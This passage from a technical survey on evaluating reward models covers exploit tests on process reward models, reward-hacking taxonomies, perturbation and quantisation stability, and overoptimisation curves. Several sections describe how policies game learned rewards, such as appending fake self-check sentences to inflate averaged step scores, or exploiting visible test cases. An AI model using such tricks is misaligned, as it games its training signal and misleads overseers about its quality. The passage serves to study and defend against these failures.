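S depends on how the developer combines the step scores. As an invented example, take the question of how many pencils there are in three boxes of 12 plus five loose ones. The solution has two steps, 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 + 5 = 41. One edit changes the answer to 43, and another also adds three sentences that claim to check the result:

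| Solution | Step scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, answer 41 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, answer 43 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, answer 43, with three extra sentences | 0.90, 0.50, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.868 | 0.50 |

The reward model notices the error, and the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so the first edit has an exploit gain of zero. The extra sentences raise the mean to 0.868, which gives a gain of 0.068. If the developer uses the minimum instead, the gain is zero for both edits. In general, adding m steps with an average score of ū to k steps with an average of r̄ changes the mean by

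$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Here that is 3/5 × (0.98 − 0.70) = 0.168. Extra steps can never raise the minimum, but rewriting the lowest-scoring step can, so using the minimum blocks only this kind of padding.

Shihab and Afrin tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 107 correct solutions to school maths problems. They found 44 exploits when they averaged the model's step scores, with a maximum gain of 0.294, but only one when they took the minimum. *Reward Under Attack* takes the minimum for this model because the model was trained to find the first error. Much of the weakness therefore comes from averaging the step scores.

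The size of the gain matters as much as the number of exploits. A second process reward model, from the RLHFlow project, had hundreds of exploits, but the largest gain was only 0.005. A third test, on a Skywork model, found no exploits because the software failed to read the model's scores and returned zero every time. Shihab and Afrin excluded this result. Before interpreting a lack of exploits as robustness, a tester should check that the scores vary and that the test can detect a known flaw.

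### What archive coverage cannot certify

A search for the single largest gain tends to return many versions of the same trick. To find a variety of exploits, Shihab and Afrin divided the edits into five types and five strengths, giving a grid of 25 cells. They searched with a quality-diversity method called MAP-Elites and kept the strongest exploit found in each cell in an archive. For Qwen with the mean, 10 of the 25 cells contained an exploit, so exploit coverage was 40%. Random edits reached 48% at the same budget, so the more elaborate search had no advantage on such a small grid.

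Shihab and Afrin prove that a repair covering 96% of the cells does not necessarily remove 96% of the danger in the worst case. Suppose each of the 25 cells has an exploit with a gain of 0.3, and a repair reduces it to at most 0.02 in 24 of them without affecting the last. The average gain is then at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031, about a tenth of what it was. But the largest gain is still 0.3, and a policy in training could find that cell. In a simulation with 576 cells of varying severity, repairing 96% of them left the worst case at 62% of its original size.

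Real coverage figures are weaker still, because a search can miss the wording with the largest gain in a cell, and some tricks don't fit the grid at all. If every possible exploit is within distance r of a tested one, and the gain changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no exploit can gain more than ε + Lr, where ε is the largest gain in the tested cases. This guarantee is useful only if Lr is small, and nobody has a reliable way to measure L or r for natural language.

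Repairing the real Qwen model by fine-tuning it on archived exploits also helped the usual case more than the worst one. The number of exploitable problems fell from eight out of 54 to between two and four, depending on the random seed. The largest gain fell proportionally less, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Fine-tuning on randomly generated exploits worked at least as well, so the archive is mainly useful as a record of what testers have tried.

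### Why one hacking rate misleads

Ulurmak and Kurban argue against combining results like these into a single rate of reward hacking, because the term covers four different mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which a task runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. All the exploits in this section belong to the first.

In one of their examples, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of V3 with additional reinforcement learning. These figures measure cheating by a policy, while GRM's 78.6% failure rate on answers without hedges measures wrong rankings by a reward model, so an average of the two would be meaningless. The two problems also need different solutions, since blocking access to a test file won't stop a reward model from overrating false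 certainty.

Ulurmak and Kurban say that a report of reward hacking should state what it counts, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the testers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole. The choice of what to count can change the rate greatly. Shihab and Afrin tried 45 edits on each of 107 problems. Their 44 exploits are 0.9% of the edits, but the search succeeded on 16.8% of the problems, or 3.7% if only gains above 0.1 count.

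Averaging scores across types of flaw can hide differences between reward models, even within one mechanism. If every type of flaw in RewardHackBench had equal weight, GRM and RM-Mistral would both average 72%. But GRM scored 44% on answers with invented court cases and 86% on answers to a similar but different prompt, while RM-Mistral scored 90% and 45%. For training a legal assistant, the difference on invented court cases matters more than the average.

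## Perturbation and repeat tests: measuring stability

Researchers have tested stability under four kinds of change that have no bearing on quality, and each needs its own measure:

| What changes | Reward models it concerns | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model scores the same answer again | Generative reward models and other judges that sample their output | Variance of the repeated scores, or how often repeated verdicts differ |
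| The wording or format, but not the meaning | All | Drop in accuracy, or rate of reversed preferences |
| The numerical precision | Any model that a developer compresses | Rate of reversed preferences compared with the uncompressed model |
| The random seed in training | Any model that developers train to give rewards | How often retrained copies prefer different answers |

### Counting reversed preferences

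The reversal rate is the share of answer pairs whose ranking changes. In this invented example, a developer compresses a reward model and compares its margins on five pairs. A positive margin means the better answer scores higher.

| Pair | Margin before | Margin after | Reversed? | Predicted chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | No | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | No | Below 0.1% |
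| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No | 7% |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Yes | 23% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | 31% |

Two of the five rankings changed, so the reversal rate is 40%. Accuracy stays at 80% because the model now gets pair 4 wrong and pair 5 right.

A ranking reverses only if the margin moves towards zero by more than its own size. The margins of pairs 2 and 4 both fell by 0.5, but only pair 4 had a margin small enough to reverse. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, a pair with margin m reverses with probability

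$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table uses σ = 0.4.

A reward model can do well on these measures without being useful. A model that gives every answer the same score passes them all but can't rank anything. A model with a consistent bias also passes. If a compliment always adds 2 points to an answer's score, repeat runs give identical scores, and a policy gains 2 points every time it adds a compliment.

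### Rewording

Two projects were precursors to rewording tests. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrast Instructions, a set of similarly worded prompts that need different answers. It tests whether a reward model detects a change in meaning, whereas a stability test keeps the meaning the same. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) included alignment robustness, a measure of how a reward model's preferences respond to altered texts.

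In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to answer pairs from RewardBench. Some follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text or a space around every punctuation mark. Others imitate everyday noise, with typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The rest target programming, maths or safety.

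The team compared rankings instead of scores because few edits leave quality exactly the same. Stray quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, but if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher.

All ten reward models, seven scalar and three generative, lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models were no more robust. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

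In RewardBench, every correct maths answer has its result in a box, while every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case, so part of the original accuracy probably came from recognising the format.

Some transformations test more than stability. One adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one. This is closer to an exploit test, because the two answers are edited differently and the comments are misleading. Another shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places in the alphabet, which mainly tests whether the model can decode the text.

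The measure also understates instability. Wu and colleagues define robustness as an unchanged ranking, but they report the drop in accuracy, which would be zero for the five invented pairs. The reversal rate is at least as large as the drop and can be much larger. They also found that some transformations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, which could disturb reinforcement learning.

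To make a reward model more stable, the team added a penalty to its training. If s is the human rating of answer y and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, the loss for one answer is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The second term penalises differences between the scores for the two wordings. Its weight, α, was 10 in the main experiments. A constant score would bring this term to zero, and only the first term prevents that, by tying the scores to human ratings.

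| Domain | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after transformations | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
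| | With penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalty made the drop smaller in every domain. On safety, however, the model with the penalty was less accurate both before and after the transformations, so a developer who compared only the drops would choose the less accurate model.

The benefit extended to transformations absent from the training data, such as typing errors. It was less consistent on paraphrases themselves, where the drop barely changed for difficult chat and rose slightly for reasoning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to compare its training method with two others.

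### Testing for a loss of confidence

Accuracy doesn't change when a perturbation weakens a preference without reversing it. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures confidence, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the preferred answer. If a typo cuts the reward margin from 3 to 0.3, confidence falls from 95% to 57%.

The audit compares confidence before and after a change, called a perturbation, on the same N answer pairs:

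1. For each pair, subtract the confidence after the perturbation from the confidence before it. A positive difference is a loss.
2. Divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This is the effect size. An average loss of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10 gives an effect size of 0.5.
3. Multiply the effect size by √N to get a test statistic t.
4. Flip the sign of each difference at random, recalculate t, and repeat this B times. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, so these random versions would look like the real data.
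5. Count the number c of random versions in which t is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

This is a paired permutation test. It doesn't assume the differences are normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues found that they often aren't.

Formally, the alternative hypothesis is that the whole distribution of confidence shifts downwards, so that for any threshold, at least as many pairs fall below it after the perturbation as before. But the t-statistic depends only on the mean and spread of the differences, so the test mainly detects a drop in average confidence. On the five invented pairs, average confidence falls from 68.5% to 68.2%, an effect size of about 0.03, so the audit would find nothing wrong even though 40% of the preferences reversed.

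Effect sizes are also easy to misread because they are relative to the spread. A loss of about a tenth of a percentage point on every pair would seldom matter, but its effect size would be very large if the loss hardly varied. The paper's decision rule therefore requires both a significant result and an effect above a tolerance. The paper's definition gives this tolerance as a loss of confidence, but the decision rule compares it with the effect size, which is on a different scale.

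### Ten perturbations and false discoveries

The audit applies ten perturbations, five to the prompt and five to the answers. With a 5% threshold and ten independent tests, a perfectly stable reward model would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

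The standard procedure sets a threshold that depends on how many results pass it. With ten tests and a 5% target, four findings each need a p-value of at most 0.02. The adapted version divides this threshold by the estimated probability that a perturbation has no effect. If that probability is 0.5 for changes to the answers, the threshold for those tests rises to 0.04. This makes real effects easier to detect in groups where they are common.

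The team audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench. These counts and maximum effect sizes come from the paper's detailed results for chat:

| Perturbation | Models with a significant loss | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes to the prompt** | | |
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 | 0.31 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.25 |
| A random username at the end | 12 | 0.51 |
| A random web link at the end | 13 | 0.53 |
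| Typing errors | 11 | 0.39 |
| **Changes to the answers** | | |
| Synonyms for key words | 20 | 0.45 |
| A longer, more detailed version | 4 | 0.77 |
| Markdown structure | 9 | 0.91 |
| Translation into another language | 22 | 0.74 |
| Translation into a longer, structured version | 11 | 0.70 |

Changes to the answers caused 66 significant losses, compared with 41 from changes to the prompt. The patterns differ greatly between models. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the three largest effects for longer or structured answers but no significant loss from any change to the prompt. ArmoRM's confidence fell only after synonym substitution and plain translation. The paper reports that 21 of the 26 models failed on both groups of perturbations, but its table shows that 15 models had significant losses in both groups, seven had them only from changes to the answers, and four had none.

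Significance isn't directly comparable between models either. An effect size of 0.11 is significant for Qwen3-8B, but 0.19 isn't for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The correction for multiple tests may explain the difference, since a larger effect size on the same pairs should give a smaller p-value.

The synonym result is hard to interpret. Some wrong answers in RM-Bench differ from the right one by a single word, such as "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Replacing that word with a loose synonym could blur the distinction the reward model should detect, so lower confidence might be reasonable. The paper describes synonyms and translation as altering the "semantic core" of an answer, although elsewhere it treats the perturbed answers as equivalent.

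The test also detects only losses of confidence. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident when the answers were longer or more structured, with effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49, so it passes the audit even though length and structure clearly influence its preferences.

The reward models lost little confidence on maths and programming but much more on chat and safety. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, for example, was very stable on code and vulnerable on safety. Zang and colleagues repeated this contrast between objective and subjective domains among the main findings in their ICML 2026 presentation. But stable confidence isn't necessarily well founded. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, even leading models often preferred wrong maths and code answers that looked more polished than the right ones. A model that is unsure or wrong from the start also has less confidence in the right answer to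 lose.

To see whether the audit predicts training results, the team chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. They used each one to train two Llama-3-8B policies, one on clean prompts and one with perturbed prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The perturbed policy's win rate tended to be lower when the reward model's risk was higher (rank correlation −0.881).

This result supports the audit, but choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to get. If every low-risk model beat every high-risk one and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. Each policy also competed against its own clean counterpart, so the result shows how much perturbation harmed training, not which reward model produced the best policy.

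### Lower numerical precision

Developers often compress reward models by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. They usually check that benchmark accuracy hardly changes. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, show why this check isn't enough. They applied four 4-bit methods to scalar reward models and generative judges and compared each with its own 16-bit version on 2,985 RewardBench pairs. These are some results for the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, where NF4 is a number format designed for neural network weights and INT4-RTN simply rounds each weight to the nearest available value:

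| Base model | Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | NF4 | −2.08 | 6.83% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | INT4-RTN | −4.96 | 12.33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | −0.03 | 3.99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | INT4-RTN | −0.34 | 3.02% |
| Qwen3 8B | NF4 | −0.20 | 1.21% |
| Qwen3 8B | INT4-RTN | −0.74 | 1.61% |

The Llama 1B model compressed with NF4 is a real case of what the five-pair example illustrates. Compression reversed 119 of the model's preferences, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed.

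The paper's results for the Qwen3 models suggest that the choice of model matters more than the compression method, which is the opposite of what the paper claims. Under NF4, the smallest Qwen3 model had 5.6 times the reversal rate of the largest, while changing from NF4 to INT4-RTN multiplied the rate by at most about 1.8. One generative judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reversed 37.6% of its preferences under INT4-RTN, which is outside the range of 1.1% to 12.3% that the abstract gives for reward models and generative judges together.

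Small reward models are more fragile because more of their margins are small relative to the error that compression adds. In the scalar models, 89% to 100% of reversals occurred where the original margin was below 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that error. Under NF4, 24.9% of comparisons had margins below 2σ for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

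Margins therefore predicted very well which preferences would reverse. On RewardBench, a randomly chosen reversed pair had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unreversed pair about 93% of the time. The normal-distribution formula did not change this ordering because, for a given model and compression method, it assigns higher reversal probabilities to pairs with smaller margins.

The formula was also worse at predicting the overall reversal rate. Shewale and colleagues measured reversals on 200 RewardBench problems and predicted the rate on the rest. Assuming the rate would be the same gave an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the formula. With 500 problems, the errors were 0.73 and 2.29. The extra data reduced the random error in the measured rate, but it couldn't correct the formula's systematic overprediction of reversals.

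The paper does not explain this overprediction. Perhaps a few large errors raise σ, while most errors are smaller than a normal distribution with that σ would imply.

When the team applied the RewardBench results to maths problems with persuasive wrong answers, the formula predicted the reversal rate with an error of 0.59 points, compared with 3.40 for the rate measured on RewardBench. The new pairs had larger margins and reversed less often, and only the formula takes margins into account. A developer should therefore measure the reversal rate on data that match the intended use, and predict it from margins only when the available data differ from that use.

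Best-of-n magnifies small changes in scores because the top answers in a large sample often score nearly the same. With 64 answers to each of 1,000 maths problems, the original and compressed Llama 1B models picked different answers on 50.3% of problems. Some of these differences came from ties, since even the 16-bit scores took only 32 to 39 distinct values per problem. On problems where each model had a single top-scoring answer, their picks differed 34.5% of the time. The final result differed on only 4.5% of problems, because most of the answers reached the same result in different words. The effect on correctness was too small to distinguish from chance.

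Compression can also make a reward model easier or harder to fool. On the maths problems with persuasive wrong answers, INT4-RTN compression raised the smallest Skywork model's failure rate from 5.87% to 10.48%. NF4 made the Skywork models easier to fool on average but made two GRM models harder to fool.

The paper is a preprint. Shewale and colleagues disclose that a language model drafted every section and built the analysis pipeline. They have released the scores and code, so others can check the calculations.

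### Repeated verdicts

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The language model GPT-5.5 judges each criterion as met or not met, and the usual reward adds up the points for those met.

The team collected three independent verdicts on each criterion in medical and scientific tasks. The verdicts were much more stable than the rewards. Any two verdicts agreed 94.9% of the time on average, but when the usual reward gave two answers different totals, their order stayed the same across repeats only 70.6% of the time.

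Small disagreements can have this effect because a reward depends on many verdicts. With ten criteria, comparing two answers takes 20 verdicts. If each has a 5.1% chance of changing on a repeat, and the changes are independent, at least one changes in 65% of repeats. Many answers to the same prompt also meet mostly the same criteria, so their order depends on the few verdicts that differ. If one answer meets eight equally weighted criteria and another meets seven, one changed verdict can produce a tie, and two can reverse the order. The remaining 29.4% can therefore include ties as well as reversals.

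The paper's alternative reward is based on item response theory, a method for analysing exams. The method estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply that criterion separates good answers from weak ones, then finds the level of answer quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards.

| Reward | Tied pairs | Order preserved among separated pairs | Separated pairs with the same order, as a share of all pairs |
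|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 25.3% | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Item response theory | 20.3% | 73.1% | 59.5% |

The last column prevents a constant reward from looking stable, because a reward that ties every pair scores zero. But the measure doesn't check quality. A reward equal to an answer's word count would rank the answers in the same order on every repeat. And if some of the tied answers are equally good, separating them lowers specificity.

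These results use criterion parameters fitted separately to 48 answers for each rubric. The version used to train policies instead predicts the parameters from the text of the prompt and criterion, so its stability could differ.

Yazdani and colleagues also measured order flips directly, but by adding simulated errors to the majority verdicts. The new reward's advantage over the sum of points depended on how noisy the judge was. At the lowest error level, the new reward reversed slightly more pairs. At the highest level, its reversal rate was 1.30 percentage points lower when errors affected only criteria on which the judge's repeated verdicts had differed, and 1.68 percentage points lower when errors could affect any criterion.

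### Retraining from another seed

Training a reward model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the initial weights of the last layer. Two copies trained on the same data can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. If each ranks 90% of pairs correctly, they can disagree on 0% to 20% of the pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different rewards to the answers of a policy trained on them, because those answers were unlike the training data. Combining several reward models reduced this problem, and helped more when the models differed in the seed used to pretrain the underlying language model, not just the seed used for reward training. But it didn't eliminate reward hacking, because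 the models often made the same errors.

The 2025 attack by Bukharin and colleagues is evidence that such disagreement can be extreme. In one experiment, the attack exploited differences between two reward models trained on the same labels in different orders, and it succeeded on every test prompt.

A developer can measure this kind of instability by training several copies with different seeds and comparing how they rank answers from the policy. Someone who downloads a single public reward model can't do this. Scoring the same answers repeatedly is no substitute, because a scalar model can give identical scores every time even if training with another seed would have produced different ones.

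## Training experiments: do the scores predict the trained model?

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on its scores and see whether the policy improves. This takes far more compute than scoring a fixed set of answers, so researchers run such experiments mainly to find out which less demanding tests predict the outcome.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Most of these experiments follow a design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. They used their gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model during optimisation.

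They plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. R is zero at the start. One formula fitted the results for best-of-n and another fitted those for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

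The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, so the curve peaks at a KL divergence (d²) of 4. Reaching that divergence takes about 147 answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt | 1 | 16 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
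|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Gold reward | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 147 would lose a third of the gain, even though the chosen answer would have a higher proxy score.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4 and a gold reward of 1.36. Its position is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it to a KL divergence of 20, so a small error in β can lead a developer to stop training far too early or too late.

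Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty for drift had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. Reinforcement learning needed much more drift than best-of-n for the same rise or fall in gold reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

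More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of larger datasets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain in gold reward is

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

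where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra drift is useful only until K reaches roughly log(pM). Data has sharply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 11%.

The team tested this relation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relation explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, the team used best-of-n and a similar method that reweights the starting policy's answers, not reinforcement learning. The bound also levels off without falling, so it can help to set a limit on drift but can't show how much worse a policy gets beyond that limit. And the proof assumes that each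 answer's quality is independent of the others', whereas a real reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on test data would hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, loss on a test set would be enough to choose a reward model.

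Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined the same question with accuracy in place of loss. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations of gold and proxy. The team then optimised the same Llama policy against both rewards and calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

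$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is a policy's average gold reward, and π₀ is the starting policy. If J is 0.2 for the starting policy, 1.2 for the policy trained on the gold reward, and 0.8 for the policy trained on the proxy, the ratio is 0.6. Training on the proxy achieved 60% of the improvement that training on the gold reward did. Wen and colleagues call this ratio a measure of regret, although a higher value means a smaller loss.

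Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with almost the same accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The most accurate of the nine proxies had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. The mean reciprocal rank would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, 0.5 if it always produced the second best, and about 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random.

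Even these correlations may be higher than they would be for public reward models. The ten reward models differ mainly in how noisy their labels were, and label noise affects accuracy and training in the same direction. Public reward models differ in many other ways, and neither ordinary nor harm-aware accuracy predicted training results well for the 13 that Shang and colleagues compared.

A simple statistical model shows what accuracy would predict if all errors were random. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings q points of gold reward on average, where q is the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the proxy score. Wen and colleagues calculated the relation between q and accuracy A numerically, but it also has a closed form:

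$$q = \sin^2\!\big(\pi (A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

An accuracy of 75% gives q = 0.5, and 90% gives q = 0.90. In this model, proxies with equal accuracy always behave the same way, and the gold reward never falls, because part of every rise in the proxy comes from a rise in the gold reward.

Neither prediction held. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold reward hardly fell under any proxy. With another gold standard, it fell noticeably under nearly all of them, although the accuracies were similar. Some of the errors must therefore be systematic, like a preference for compliments, and accuracy doesn't distinguish systematic errors from random ones.

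### Which test answers make accuracy more informative

Correctness on math problems is a cleaner gold measure than another reward model's score, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, ACL 2025) uses it to compare 14 public reward models, including process reward models, on two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

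They first needed a single number for overoptimisation. The policy wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, and the team fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold reward and to the proxy reward. If f is the gold curve, g is the proxy curve and x is the square root of the KL divergence, the degree of overoptimisation is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

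where k is the end of the measured range. Take the gold curve from the worked example, x − 0.25x², and a proxy curve of x − 0.1x². Between 0 and 2, the areas under them are 1.33 and 1.73, so γ is 0.40/1.33, or 0.30. A γ of zero means that the two curves coincide. Because γ compares areas, it depends on how the tester scales the two rewards, and it penalises a proxy that underrates the policy as much as one that overrates it.

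γ was closely related to how well the reward models worked in practice. For PPO, it explained more than 70% of the variation between them (r² > 0.7). It also had a strong relation with best-of-64 results, but part of that agreement is automatic when the problems are the same ones from which the team calculated γ. The PPO results and a second test on Chinese university entrance problems are more independent evidence.

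Measuring γ takes over 500,000 answers per reward model, so the team looked for a small test set that would give the same information. They tried 16 designs. These are some of the r² values between test score and γ, with correct answers as the gold measure:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.032 | 0.010 |
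| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.214 | 0.068 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.943 | 0.841 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for maths, produces scores that have almost no relation to γ. Human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the machine-written versions, so a reward model can tell right from wrong by length alone. The three-styles design, which resembles RM-Bench, tests whether style misleads a reward model, but all its wrong answers contain the same mistake. Taking wrong answers from several models covers more kinds of mistake.

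The last row counts a prompt as correct only if every right answer outscores every wrong one. Averaging over the nine possible pairs instead lowers the r² with γ to 0.892 and 0.711, but predicts PPO results better. A design whose r² with γ was close to 0.9 had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO results, while the best design for PPO had more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues' main caveat, based on these results and Goodhart's law, is that developers should use γ to check a benchmark, not as the goal of its design. This is sensible, since γ comes from best-of-n and PPO is a different algorithm. However, with 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

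Wen and colleagues also tried five test answers per prompt instead of two, which raised the rank correlation only from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. They found no consistent benefit from taking the test answers from the policy. Compared with answers from three other models, the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.65) and the lowest for best-of-n (0.64). These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the estimates, so they are weak evidence against the advice to test on-policy, which follows from Razin and colleagues' theory.

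The correlation also depends on the subject of the prompts. In best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with maths results. In PPO, the correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted maths results better. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt affects the policy's answers to others, which can't happen in best-of-n because the policy doesn't change.

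### The reward model's origin

The largest comparison is the best-of-n study by Malik and colleagues, which covered 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they selected. The correlation was highest for the Factuality domain. Because the reward models varied widely in quality, the result mainly shows that RewardBench 2 separates weak models from strong ones. The correlation would probably be lower among the top few.

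The team used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A comparable model trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average to about 60.

This plateau may hide some differences. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a reward model that ruined the policy late in training could look as good as one that didn't.

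The plateau also applied only to reward models with the same origin as the policy. When the team used reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, performance dropped sharply, and some of those with the highest scores often failed to improve the policy at all. Both model families descend from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. A reward model trained only on preference data with a different mix of prompts also did worse. The gap remained when the team weakened the drift penalty.

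Malik and colleagues don't identify the cause. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, including its data and training settings, and applying it to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

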